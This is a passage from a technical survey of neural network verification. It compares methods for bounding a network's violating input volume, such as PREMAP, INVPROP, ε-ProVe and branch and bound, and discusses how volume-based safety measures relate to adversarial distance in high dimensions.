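The number of perturbed pixels is a poor guide to how hard the preimage is to approximate. With noise of up to 0.06 on all 784 pixels, two polytopes covered the whole preimage, up to sampling error. A patch of 16 pixels was much harder, because those pixels could take any value from black to white, which left far more neurons unstable. For a 7 × 7 patch in the corner of the image, where pixels affect the output less, seven polytopes covered 86% of the preimage.

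The terms with β helped most when every pixel had noise. At a noise level of 0.09, coverage reached only 16.5% without them. At 0.07, they reduced the number of polytopes from 247 to 40 and the time from 131 to 29 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues also compared PREMAP with an exact method by Matoba and Fleuret. For the parking network, the exact preimage consisted of 13 polytopes on average and took 53 minutes to compute. For VCAS, it consisted of 131 polytopes and took 106 minutes, nearly 600 times as long as PREMAP's approximation.

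This shows that PREMAP is fast, but it understates what exact methods can do. A layer of 20 neurons over two inputs has at most 211 linear regions, and Hyperlyve can list tens of thousands in seconds. For small networks like these, exact enumeration should now be at least as practical as PREMAP. PREMAP has a clearer advantage on images, where no exact method in these comparisons could finish.

Another test compared PREMAP with α,β-CROWN, a leading yes-or-no verifier. For noise of 0.04 on one digit image, α,β-CROWN reached no answer within its five-minute limit. In three seconds, PREMAP found two polytopes that covered every sampled point. This does not prove that every image in the region is classified correctly, because a small uncovered part could still contain a misclassified image.

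### PREMAP2 and other successors

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) made neuron splitting much faster. Its program, PREMAP2, gives priority to neurons whose relaxation loses the most accuracy, instead of looking for the most even split, as before. One of its four measures is the vertical distance between a neuron's two lines at s = 0, which is −lu/(u − l). This is 1/2 for both neurons in the two-input example. PREMAP2 also uses each split to tighten the limits on earlier neurons, and it settles several neurons at once when all the sampled points lie on one side of them.

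With neuron splits and a ten-minute limit, the original PREMAP reached 49% coverage on Lunarlander, while PREMAP2 reached the 75% target in 30 seconds. On Dubinsrejoin, PREMAP covered nothing and PREMAP2 covered 46.5%. But PREMAP had already reached 75% on the same Dubinsrejoin region in about three minutes by splitting on inputs instead. The improvement therefore matters mainly for networks with too many inputs to split on.

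Björklund and colleagues tested such networks on images of traffic signs in which a small patch could take any colours, leaving 27 to 108 inputs free. The table gives the share of cases in which each program reached 90% coverage within ten minutes. ProbSpec is the box-splitting method of Boetius and colleagues.

| Network | PREMAP | PREMAP2 | ProbSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 50% | 85% | 29% |
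| Convolutional | 36% | 70% | 13% |

A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image. It has fewer weights than the fully connected network but many more neurons, 28,800 in the first layer alone, so there are many more possible splits.

PREMAP2 also measures the uncertainty of its volume estimates. A piece bounded by neuron splits has no simple volume formula, so PREMAP2 multiplies the fractions of sampled points that remained after each split, much as Dyer, Frieze and Kannan multiplied the volume ratios of nested bodies. When few points are left in a piece, it draws more by hit-and-run. It then resamples the points about a thousand times, recomputes the product each time, and reports an interval from the results. With 2,000 points per piece, most of the 90% intervals were less than one percentage point wide.

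These intervals describe the scatter of the sampled points. They do not account for error from a random walk that is too short, and they fail when the sample misses a small set completely, because every resampled estimate is then zero.

Users can also weight the inputs to get a probability under a non-uniform distribution. Björklund and colleagues used this to compare how often a network predicts a high income for women and for men. Their upper bound for women averaged 53.2%, and their lower bound for men averaged 66.9%. They conclude that the model always violates a parity threshold of 0.15, but if the threshold refers to a difference, as in their discussion of a smaller network, these bounds guarantee a difference of only 0.137.

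Other successors no longer guarantee that their regions lie inside the preimage. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) trains a random forest, a collection of randomized decision trees, to propose input regions that satisfy a property. Further sampling refines the regions and gives statistical guarantees on how pure they are and how much of the preimage they cover. The training loop in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* also has a probabilistic guarantee on its coverage of unsafe regions. Such a guarantee may be enough for choosing training examples, but it does not give a guaranteed minimum for the violation rate.

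### Enclosing the violations from outside

An outer approximation contains the whole preimage and possibly other inputs. An outer approximation of the violating set gives an upper bound on the violation rate, and every input outside it is safe. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha et al., 2023) introduced INVPROP, which computes outer approximations and uses the output condition to narrow the range of values each neuron can take.

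In the two-input example, after the split on h₁, the half with x₁ ≤ x₂ has y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2, so a violation there requires x₁ + x₂ > 1. Since x₁ + x₂ − 1 is the pre-activation of h₂, h₂ must be active for every violation in this half. Repeating the calculation with h₂ active gives y = x₁ + x₂ − 1, and the area of the enclosure shrinks from 1/4 to its exact value of 1/16. One round of the same reasoning in the other half reduces the area of its enclosure from 5/12 to about 0.37. The upper bound on the violation rate falls from 66.7% to 43.5% without another split.

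In a test on a simple control system, INVPROP enclosed the states that lead to an obstacle up to ten steps later. Its approximation ratio was 1.46, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method, where a ratio of 1 would be exact. INVPROP also ran on networks with up to 167,000 neurons and 8,112 inputs.

Narrowing the ranges in every layer requires a separate pass back to the input for each layer, so the work grows with the square of the number of layers. In *PREMAP*, Zhang and colleagues found INVPROP slightly tighter and faster than PREMAP on the parking network but slower on larger controllers. On Dubinsrejoin, PREMAP's enclosure had 1.23 times the preimage's estimated volume after 9 seconds, while INVPROP's had 1.88 times after 6 minutes. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining PREMAP's choice of splits with INVPROP's tighter ranges.

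*Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) encloses the unsafe inputs with zonotopes. A zonotope is a star set whose only constraint is that each coefficient lies between −1 and 1. The method relaxes an unstable neuron instead of splitting on it, and adds a new coefficient for the error. As with star sets, an inequality on the output becomes an inequality on the coefficients. Setting the error coefficients to their least favourable values leaves an inequality on the input alone, which every unsafe input satisfies.

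In the two-input example, this removes seven eighths of the input set in one step. The program can then propagate the smaller set through the network and repeat the step, which often tightens the set further. In another example, no inputs remain after four rounds, which proves the network safe.

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) combines this method with splitting to cover the surface where a barrier certificate is zero. Such a surface normally has no volume, so the volume of the cover measures only how loose the cover is.

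## Bounding the violating volume with boxes

The volume of a box is the product of its side lengths, so a program that works only with boxes never has to compute the volume of a polytope. It cuts the input region into boxes and tries to prove that each one is entirely safe or entirely violating. The total volume of the violating boxes is a lower bound on the violating volume, and adding the volume of the undecided boxes gives an upper bound. To narrow the gap, the program cuts the undecided boxes into smaller ones and tries again.

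### Three rounds on the two-input example

In the two-input example, y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), a violation means y > 1/2, and the true rate is 5/16, or 31.25%. Suppose the program halves both sides of every undecided box in each round and always recognises a wholly safe or wholly violating box. (Edges where y is exactly 1/2 have no area and do not matter.)

1. The two left quarters of the square are safe, because y never exceeds 1/2 there. The two right quarters contain both safe and violating inputs.
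2. The right half now consists of eight boxes with side 1/4. The four with x₁ ≥ 3/4 are violating. Of the other four, the middle two are safe and the top and bottom ones are undecided.
3. A slanted edge of the violating set runs from corner to corner of each undecided box. After the next cut, one quarter of the box is violating, one is safe, and the edge passes through the other two.

| Round | Side of the new boxes | Violating area | Undecided boxes | Undecided area | Bounds on the rate |
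|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 1/2 | 0% to 50% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/8 | 25% to 37.5% |
| 3 | 1/8 | 9/32 | 4 | 1/16 | 28.1% to 34.4% |

From then on, each round doubles the number of undecided boxes and halves the gap. After nine rounds the gap is just under 0.1 percentage points, with 256 boxes still undecided.

A real program may need more rounds, because its bounds are not always tight. In the box with x₁ from 3/4 to 1 and x₂ from 1/4 to 1/2, the first neuron's output lies between 1/4 and 3/4 and the second's between 0 and 1/2. Adding these ranges gives only 1/4 ≤ y ≤ 5/4, which leaves the box undecided. If the program instead keeps the outputs as linear functions of the inputs, x₂ cancels and y = 2x₁ − 1. This is at least 1/2, so the whole box is violating.

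### Slanted boundaries and many inputs

After two rounds, no box crossed the vertical edge at x₁ = 3/4, because a cut fell exactly on it. No cut can fall along a slanted edge, so boxes can only approximate one with ever smaller steps, while a polytope method can describe it exactly with one inequality.

In n dimensions, a slanted boundary passes through roughly (1/s)ⁿ⁻¹ boxes of side s. Each of these undecided boxes has volume sⁿ, so the gap, which is their total volume, is about s. Halving s halves the gap but multiplies the number of undecided boxes by 2ⁿ⁻¹. Ignoring constants, a gap of 1/128 leaves 128 undecided boxes with two inputs, 268 million with five, and 7 × 10¹⁶ with nine.

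Halving every side also turns one box into 2ⁿ boxes, which is about a million for 20 inputs and about 10²³⁶ for a digit image with 784 pixels. Programs therefore usually cut one side at a time. This saves a lot of work when the output depends mainly on a few inputs, but a boundary that slants in every direction eventually requires cuts along every side.

### Counting violations exactly

In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari and colleagues apply this subdivision with an ordinary yes-or-no verifier. They use it to check whether each box contains a violation and whether it contains a safe input. If the box lacks either one, it is settled. Otherwise they cut it in half and repeat. They treat the inputs as points on a fine grid, so the process ends and the count is exact for that grid. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an earlier tool, ProVe,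 which overestimates the unsafe region.

The exact counter took 196 to 234 minutes on networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons. With five or ten inputs, it did not finish within 24 hours. Listing linear regions should be much faster for the two-input networks, because they have at most 529² = 279,841 regions and Hyperlyve listed about that many for another two-input network in 78 seconds.

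Marzari and colleagues also proposed a randomized method, CountingProVe. It repeatedly cuts a box so that about half of the sampled violations lie on each side, keeping one side at random after each cut. After s cuts, it counts the violations in the remaining box and multiplies the count by 2ˢ. Each violation has probability 2⁻ˢ of being in the remaining box, so the result is correct on average, even if the cuts are badly balanced.

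To get a lower bound, the method multiplies this result by 2^(−β), for a small β > 0. By Markov's inequality, one run exceeds the true rate with probability at most 2^(−β), and the smallest of t runs does so with probability at most 2^(−βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, the latter limit is 1/128. Applying the same method to the safe inputs gives an upper bound. Both bounds hold together with probability at least 98.4%. The paper gives a slightly higher figure, 99%, because it does not add the two chances of error.

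On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, CountingProVe took about four hours per network, and its intervals were 2.8 percentage points wide on average. About 13,000 uniform random samples would give an interval of that width at 99% confidence, so the method has no clear advantage over plain sampling here.

The later exact counter by Marzari and colleagues checks boxes in parallel and uses linear bounds to reduce the number of cuts. It took 4.6 to 12.4 hours per network to find the ACAS Xu rates quoted in the first section (0.15%, 1.43% and 2.2%). To explain the difficulty, Marzari and colleagues say that five inputs with 12 splits each give 5 · 2¹², or 20,480, boxes. If every split halves every interval, the number is (2¹²)⁵, or about 10¹⁸.

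### Accepting boxes on statistical evidence

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) replaces the proof for each box with a random test. Its program, ε-ProVe, draws n uniform points from a box and runs the network on them. It accepts the box as safe if all the outputs are safe, and as violating if all are violating. Otherwise it cuts the box, unless the box is already at the minimum size.

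If more than a fraction 1 − R of a box is violating, all n points are safe with probability less than Rⁿ. The theorem extends this to m accepted boxes. If

n ≥ log(1 − α^(1/m)) / log R,

then with probability at least α, at most a fraction 1 − R of each box accepted as safe is violating. For R = 99.5%, α = 99.9% and 10,000 boxes, this requires 3,216 points per box, and the experiments used 3,500.

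The proof takes m to be the number of accepted boxes, but the program could wrongly accept any box it tests, so m should be the number of tested boxes. With 3,500 points per box, the 99.9% guarantee holds for up to about 41,000 tests.

Under the theorem, the accepted boxes also cover at least a fraction ((k − 2)/k)ᵈ of the safe volume. Here d is the number of inputs, and k is the largest whole number for which the safe set can be divided into boxes with sides of at least kε, in a region with sides of length 1. But the theorem requires εᵈ > 1 − R. With R = 99.5% and five inputs, ε must be above 0.34, so k is at most 2 and the lower bound on coverage is zero. The guarantee on the accepted boxes holds without this condition.

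In practice, coverage was good. The table compares the safe share ε-ProVe found with an exact count for the first network and with an estimate from a million random samples for the others.

| Network | Inputs | Safe boxes | Share accepted as safe | Reference value | Time for ε-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network | 2 | 335 | 78.5% | 79.1% | 0.4 s |
| ACAS Xu 2.1 | 5 | 2,462 | 97.5% | 99.3% | 27 s |
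| Robot navigation | 22 | 545 | 64.7% | 67.6% | 61 s |

The random samples took only about half a second per network, so the advantage of ε-ProVe is that it also shows where the safe inputs are. The number of boxes depends heavily on how it chooses the cuts. On ACAS Xu 2.1, a rule that separates safe samples from violating ones gave the 2,462 boxes in the table, while cutting a randomly chosen input at the median of its safe samples gave 22,853.

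Up to 0.5% of each accepted box may be violating, so the safe share can be smaller than the accepted share. For ACAS Xu 2.1, the guaranteed minimum for the safe share is 0.995 · 97.47%, or about 97.0%. For another ACAS Xu network, ε-ProVe accepted the whole input region as a single safe box. This result shows only that the violation rate is probably below 0.5%. A formal verifier confirmed that there were no violations.

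### Bounds that always hold

The branch-and-bound program by Boetius and colleagues accepts a box only with a proof. It repeats four steps.

1. Select the undecided boxes with the highest probability.
2. Compute linear bounds on the network's output over each box, using a method called CROWN.
3. Add the boxes that these bounds settle to the safe or violating total.
4. Cut each of the others along one input, chosen by a quick estimate of how much each possible cut would tighten the bounds.

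A user can stop the program at any time and still have valid bounds, apart from rounding errors, which the program does not control. Boetius and colleagues prove that the bounds converge to the true probability if the program keeps cutting every input and the output lies exactly on the threshold with probability zero. Their fastest rule for choosing an input might not keep cutting every input. Cutting the longest side at regular intervals ensures that the proof applies and slows the program only slightly.

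The table gives their bounds on the violation rates of the three ACAS Xu networks whose exact rates are known. The last column is ε-ProVe's upper bound, which holds with 99.9% confidence.

| Network | Exact rate | After 10 s | After 1 min | After 1 h | ε-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.43% | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% | 3.61% in 65 s |
| 4.9 | 0.15% | 0–3.31% | 0–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.73% in 20 s |
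| 5.8 | 2.20% | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% | 4.52% in 57 s |

For network 4.3, running 360 times as long narrowed the gap by a factor of 4.4. This matches the estimate for slanted boundaries, which predicts that with five inputs the gap shrinks as the fourth root of the number of boxes. The gaps for the other two networks shrank faster, by factors of 5 and 16.

Bounds that hold with certainty are sometimes faster to compute than statistical ones. In 13 of 36 ACAS Xu cases, the program found a tighter upper bound than ε-ProVe in less time, on an older desktop computer without a graphics card. But a million random samples take about half a second and estimate the rate to within 0.16 percentage points at 99% confidence, so the extra hour of computation is worthwhile only if the user needs certainty.

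### Placing cuts near the boundary

Cutting boxes in the middle can create many unnecessary boxes. If the threshold in the two-input example were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the vertical edge of the violating set would be at x₁ = 0.7, and repeated halving would never place a cut exactly on it.

The hull-generation method of Li and colleagues uses random samples to choose where to cut each undecided box. It keeps mainly the samples whose outputs are close to the safety threshold, then fits a regression tree, a set of nested cuts that group samples with similar outputs. Each leaf of the tree is a smaller box, which the program tries to settle with CROWN. As in PREMAP, the samples affect how tight the bounds are but not whether they hold.

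On the nine ACAS Xu networks from the comparison with ProbStar, the hull method reached gaps of 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points between the bounds in 47 to 386 seconds with a graphics card. Plain branch and bound did not finish within two hours on any of them. Both methods produced bounds on similar networks with smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. On one of these, the hull method reached a gap of 1.4 points in 68 seconds, while plain branch and bound took 1,413 seconds to reach 1.6 points.

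The plain version always halves the longest side, while Boetius and colleagues' own program chooses its cuts more carefully, so these results do not show that the hull method is faster than that program. Li and colleagues also chose their settings by trying 250 combinations on one of the nine networks, and that network then had the narrowest gap.

The bounds were much looser with nine inputs. In four tests on the rocket-landing controller, the gap ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points after 13 to 34 seconds. The program ignored boxes with a probability below 0.001, and a lower cutoff would narrow the gap but take longer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

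### Inputs that are not uniformly distributed

To turn a volume into a probability, the program replaces each side length by the probability that the input lies on that side. If the inputs are independent and Fᵢ(z) is the probability that xᵢ is at most z, the box [a₁, b₁] × … × [aₙ, bₙ] has probability

(F₁(b₁) − F₁(a₁)) · … · (Fₙ(bₙ) − Fₙ(aₙ)).

The proofs about the boxes stay the same. Suppose that in the two-input example x₁ is more likely to be large, with F₁(z) = z², while x₂ is still uniform. After the second round, the violating boxes have probability 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16, and the undecided boxes have probability (9/16 − 1/4) · 1/2 = 5/32. The probability of a violation is therefore between 43.8% and 59.4%. The exact value is 25/48, or about 52.1%.

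Boetius and colleagues extend this to several kinds of dependent inputs. Correlated Gaussian inputs can be written as a linear function of independent ones, so the program adds that function to the network as a first layer. For unbounded inputs, it splits their range at 0, then at 1, 2, 4 and so on, until the remaining tail has negligible probability. It also accepts Bayesian networks, which describe a distribution through the probabilities of each variable given some of the others.

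They used a Bayesian network to test whether income predictors trained on US census data favoured one sex. The program finished in less than 30 minutes with up to seven inputs but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight. With four inputs, enlarging the predictor from ten neurons to 10,000 had little effect on the running time. The larger predictors were no more accurate, so their decision boundaries may have been no more complicated.

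All these methods require a known distribution. *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) allows both the distribution of each input and the dependence between inputs to be only partly known. Its bounds hold for every distribution that fits the available information.

If each input in the two-input example is uniform but nothing is known about how they are related, the upper bound after the second round rises from 37.5% to 50%. The violating strip x₁ ≥ 3/4 still has probability 1/4, but the two undecided boxes, which require x₁ to lie between 1/2 and 3/4, can together have any probability from 0 to 1/4. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues instead pass such ranges through the network layer by layer. The work grows exponentially with the number of neurons per layer, and they have not yet implemented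 the method.

### Unsafe boxes in a robot's safety filter

In *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025) use boxes from ε-ProVe to correct a robot's actions. They record the situations in which a navigation network makes unsafe choices during training, define a small input region around each situation, and list the unsafe boxes in that region. The network's inputs include 15 distance readings, the robot's position and orientation, and the direction and distance to its target.

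While the robot moves, a safety filter checks the speed and turning rate that the network chooses. If they would take the robot too close to an obstacle or an unsafe area, the filter solves a small optimization problem to adjust them. Marzari and colleagues tested the system in simulation on a wheeled robot and an aquatic drone, and then on a real robot. They report no safety violations during deployment.

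They describe the use of ε-ProVe as conservative, because mistaking a safe area for an unsafe one does no harm. But its guarantee for an unsafe box limits only how much safe area the box contains. Unsafe inputs can still lie outside the listed boxes, either in mixed boxes that reached the minimum size or in situations that never came up in training. A more cautious filter would treat an input as unsafe unless it lies in a box accepted as safe.

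## What a violating volume means when inputs have many dimensions

For a controller with five inputs, a violation rate of one in a million corresponds to a small part of the input region. But for an image with 784 pixels, a box with the same share of the volume can be almost as wide as the whole region in every dimension. Judging a network's safety by volume can therefore give a different result from judging it by distance, and the difference grows with the number of inputs.

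### Volume and length

In n dimensions, a cube with side length s fills a fraction sⁿ of the unit cube, so a cube that fills one millionth of it has side length 10^(−6/n).

| Inputs | Side of a cube with one millionth of the volume | Volume left after halving every side |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 25% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| 20 | 50% | 10⁻⁶ |
| 784 | 98.3% | 10⁻²³⁶ |
| 3,072 | 99.6% | 10⁻⁹²⁵ |

Small changes in length have a large effect on volume when there are many dimensions. Moving every face of a cube with side 0.5 outwards by 0.01 raises its volume by 22% in five dimensions and multiplies it by about 23 trillion in 784 dimensions.

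A rare violation can also be close to most inputs. Suppose a network violates a property when the average of its input's coordinates exceeds a threshold, and we choose the threshold so that the violation rate is one in a million. If each coordinate is between 0 and 1, the threshold is 0.967 for five coordinates but only 0.549 for 784, because the average of so many random numbers is almost always close to 0.5.

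From the centre of the cube, every input has to rise by 0.467 to reach a violation in five dimensions, a straight-line distance of 1.04. In 784 dimensions, every input has to rise by 0.049, a distance of 1.37. A typical random point is 0.65 from the centre in five dimensions and 8.1 in 784, so the violating set is farther away than a typical point in five dimensions but only about a sixth as far in 784.

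### Concentration of measure

This closeness does not depend on the shape of the violating set. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost all points lie near any set that is not too small, which is called concentration of measure. For the unit cube, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, quote the bound that if a set fills at least half of the cube, all but a fraction of at most e^(−πε²) of the cube lies within distance ε of the set. At ε = 2, that fraction is at most 3.5 in a million in any dimension.

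They extend the argument to smaller sets. If a set fills more than a fraction V of the cube, the distance has to grow by √(ln(1/V)/π), which is 2.1 when V is one millionth. At least 95% of the cube therefore lies within 3.1 of any set that fills more than a millionth of it. In 784 dimensions, two random points are typically 11.4 apart, so 3.1 is close. In five dimensions, the bound is true but useless, because no two points of the cube are more than 2.24 apart.

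### What volume measures well

Webb and colleagues measure the probability of a violation because some risk is acceptable in most applications. A network that classifies objects in front of a car will almost certainly misclassify some inputs, and the manufacturer needs to know whether these errors are rare enough.

One test of this measure used a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network violated 172 of 500 properties. Ten billion uniform samples found no violations of the eight properties whose violations were rarest. A rare-event sampler found violations of all 172, typically in about three seconds per property. It repeatedly keeps the 10% of its points closest to a violation and spreads them out again with a random walk.

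The measure also shows trends that a yes-or-no check can miss. In one experiment, a digit classifier learned to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Violations became rarer for changes of up to 0.2 as well, but for changes of up to 0.3 they became more common again after about 20 rounds of training.

Later researchers call this idea probabilistic robustness. In *Robustness of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) require a network to be robust with probability at least 1 − ε over inputs from a non-adversarial distribution. They argue that practical networks are unlikely to meet the worst-case requirement. Robey and others turned the idea into a training method in a 2022 paper that forms part of *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). They train networks to be robust to most perturbations instead of all, because worst-case training tends to be too conservative.

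### Why an attacker can ignore volume

The probability that uniform random noise causes a violation is proportional to the violating volume, but an attacker needs only one violating input. Suppose an image has 3,072 pixel values, and noise changes each one independently by a uniformly random amount between −r and r. Suppose also that the network fails when the average change exceeds r/4, after each change is multiplied by a fixed sign, +1 or −1, for that pixel value. An attacker can cause a failure by changing every value by slightly more than r/4 in the direction of its sign. By Hoeffding's inequality, random noise causes a failure with probability below 10⁻⁴¹.

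*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) makes the same point in reverse, arguing that if adversarial inputs filled much volume, a few noisy copies of an image would be enough to find one.

Real networks behave similarly. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods on 229 networks. The table shows three versions of one network that classifies small colour photographs. The noise columns cover only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, and give the average share of their noisy copies that it also classifies correctly. AutoAttack is a collection of strong attack algorithms, and adversarial training means training on inputs that an attack has altered.

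| Training | Accuracy without noise | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0% |
| With uniform noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |

With standard training, the network misclassified at most 1% of the noisy copies for nearly 90% of these images, yet the attack succeeded on every image. Training with noise reduced the violating volume further but did not protect against the attack. Adversarial training reduced the violating volume and improved resistance to the attack, but it lowered ordinary accuracy by 11 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods that train only for probabilistic robustness.

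Webb and colleagues accept this limit on their measure. They write that the distance to the closest counterexample may matter more against an effective adversary than how common counterexamples are. The counterexamples may even form a set with probability zero.

### Combining volume with distance

One way to account for both is to measure the volume of inputs within a given distance of a violation. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) uses the boundary volume, which is the probability that a random input lies within distance r of the classification boundary. It describes fragile classifiers as having many tiny "islands" of wrong answers. These islands can have little total volume and still produce a large boundary volume, because a small change can move an ordinary input onto one.

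In the two-input example from the first section, the inner edges of the violating set have a total length of about 1.21, so a strip 0.01 wide on their safe side covers about 1.2% of the square. An attacker who can move the input by 0.01 therefore succeeds on about 32.5% of the square, slightly more than the 31.25% violation rate. This correction is small in two dimensions but can be much larger in high dimensions, as the widened cube in 784 dimensions shows.

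Lange and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian inputs, an algorithm can learn a classifier with small boundary volume and nearly the best possible accuracy. They assume that some accurate classifier has a boundary ratio (the boundary volume divided by r) below K. For small r, the running time is about d^(K²/ε²), where d is the number of inputs and ε is the excess error, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent. With K = 1, ε = 0.1 and 784 inputs, that is about 10²⁸⁹ steps, so the result shows that such learning is possible in principle but doesn't give a practical method.

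### From an error rate to a distance

For Gaussian noise, a simple formula links the two measures when the boundary is flat. Let x₀ be a correctly classified input, and add independent noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate. Suppose the errors form a half-space whose boundary is at distance d from x₀. Only the noise component perpendicular to the boundary matters, and it is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in any dimension. The error rate is therefore

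μ = Φ(−d/σ), which gives d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.1 and the error rate is 1%. The nearest error is then 0.23 away from the original input. A typical noisy copy in n dimensions is σ√n away, which is 0.17 in three dimensions and 5.54 for an image with 3,072 values. For the image, a typical noisy copy is about 24 times as far away as the nearest error.

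The distance to the boundary grows very slowly as the error rate falls. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000, to one in a million, only about doubles the distance, to 0.48.

For error sets of any other shape, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality takes the place of the formula. If X is a noisy point and E is an error set with probability μ, then

P(X is within ε of E) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ).

The right-hand side is one half when ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), so at least half of the noisy points are within that distance of an error. Errors that fill a half-space are as far from the noisy points as possible.

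The inequality bounds the distance from typical noisy points, not from x₀ itself. Let E be the set of points more than 5.71 from x₀, again with σ = 0.1 and 3,072 dimensions. E also has probability about 1%. The median noisy point is less than 0.17 from E, as the inequality requires, but x₀ is 5.71 away instead of 0.23. An error set can also come arbitrarily close to x₀, because a tiny ball of errors next to x₀ adds almost nothing to μ.

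The violating set of a ReLU network is a union of polytopes, and this gives a bound from x₀ after all. Suppose there are k polytopes with a total probability of μ. At least one of them has probability μ/k or more. If its distance from x₀ is d, then because it is convex, it lies entirely in a half-space at distance d, which has probability Φ(−d/σ). Hence

d ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ/k).

With a million polytopes and the same noise, an error rate of 1% guarantees a violation within 0.56 of x₀, about a tenth of the distance to a typical noisy copy. For all the errors to lie more than 5.71 from x₀, there would have to be over 10⁷⁰⁰ polytopes. A nonzero violation rate under noise therefore limits how far the nearest violation can be from x₀, but not how close it can be.

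### The concentric spheres

Researchers first tested these ideas on artificial data. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell apart points on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. In 500 dimensions, a ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, classified 20 million new points without an error.

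An attack that moved along the sphere still found errors. On average, the nearest error it found was 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors in the trained networks, although some may have existed.

Their theorem shows that, for any classifier with accuracy p on the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. With the constant set to 1, as in their plots, an error rate of one in 10 million limits the average distance to 0.23 in 500 dimensions. They trained 60 networks of three designs with different amounts of data, and each network's average distance was close to the largest possible for its measured error rate.

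The theorem does not apply to a classifier with no errors. A simpler network with quadratic units learned the spheres perfectly when it had unlimited training data, but not with a million examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that is almost perfect with a modest amount of data. Two random points on a sphere of radius r are nearly always about 1.41r apart, so points on the inner sphere are close enough for the method to link them, while those on the outer sphere remain isolated.

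Gilmer and colleagues also found that handwritten digits behave differently from spheres. They constructed a set that contained 1% of the digit images and was at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, much closer than its error rate required.

### Measurements in noisy images

Ford and colleagues applied the half-space formula to photographs. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. For several networks, most distances to these errors were close to the formula's prediction. The main exception was an adversarially trained network, whose errors were farther away than predicted.

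They also measured distances from the noisy copies, since the isoperimetric inequality bounds those distances. They attacked 1,000 noisy copies of each image and took the median distance. All five networks came close to the theoretical limit.

The formula can still be far off for individual images. A network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of one panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted the nearest "poodle" at distance 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. But when any wrong label counted, the attack found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

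Handwritten digits were again an exception. An adversarially trained network was robust to small changes, apparently because it had learned to round pixels to black or white, but its accuracy under strong Gaussian noise was only 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Adversarial training had moved the errors farther from the clean images but increased their volume under noise.

### Do real images satisfy the theory?

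The spheres theorem starts from a nonzero error rate. Other results, as *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) explains, apply even to classifiers that make no errors on clean inputs. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), Shafahi and others considered a class of images whose probability density in the pixel cube never exceeds U. If the classifier assigns less than half the cube to that class, a random image from it is misclassified or has an adversarial example within distance ε with probability at least

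1 − U · e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

This is close to 1 for moderate ε, but only if U is not too large.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested that condition in 2026. For each class of images, they aligned a box with the main directions of variation and made it just large enough to contain all the samples. For 32 × 32 pixel seed photographs, the average box had a volume of about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷. They generated most of the samples by flipping, cropping and filtering a few hundred originals per class, so this is only a rough indication of the true volume. But U could be at least 10¹⁰⁶⁷, and the theorem would then guarantee nothing until pixels change by about half their full range.

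The study covered 192 networks and three sets of images, each at resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400. For the most robust network at each resolution, the mean squared change per pixel that an attack needed for a 90% success rate fell as resolution increased, by a factor of about 6 on food photographs and more than 20 on AI-generated images.

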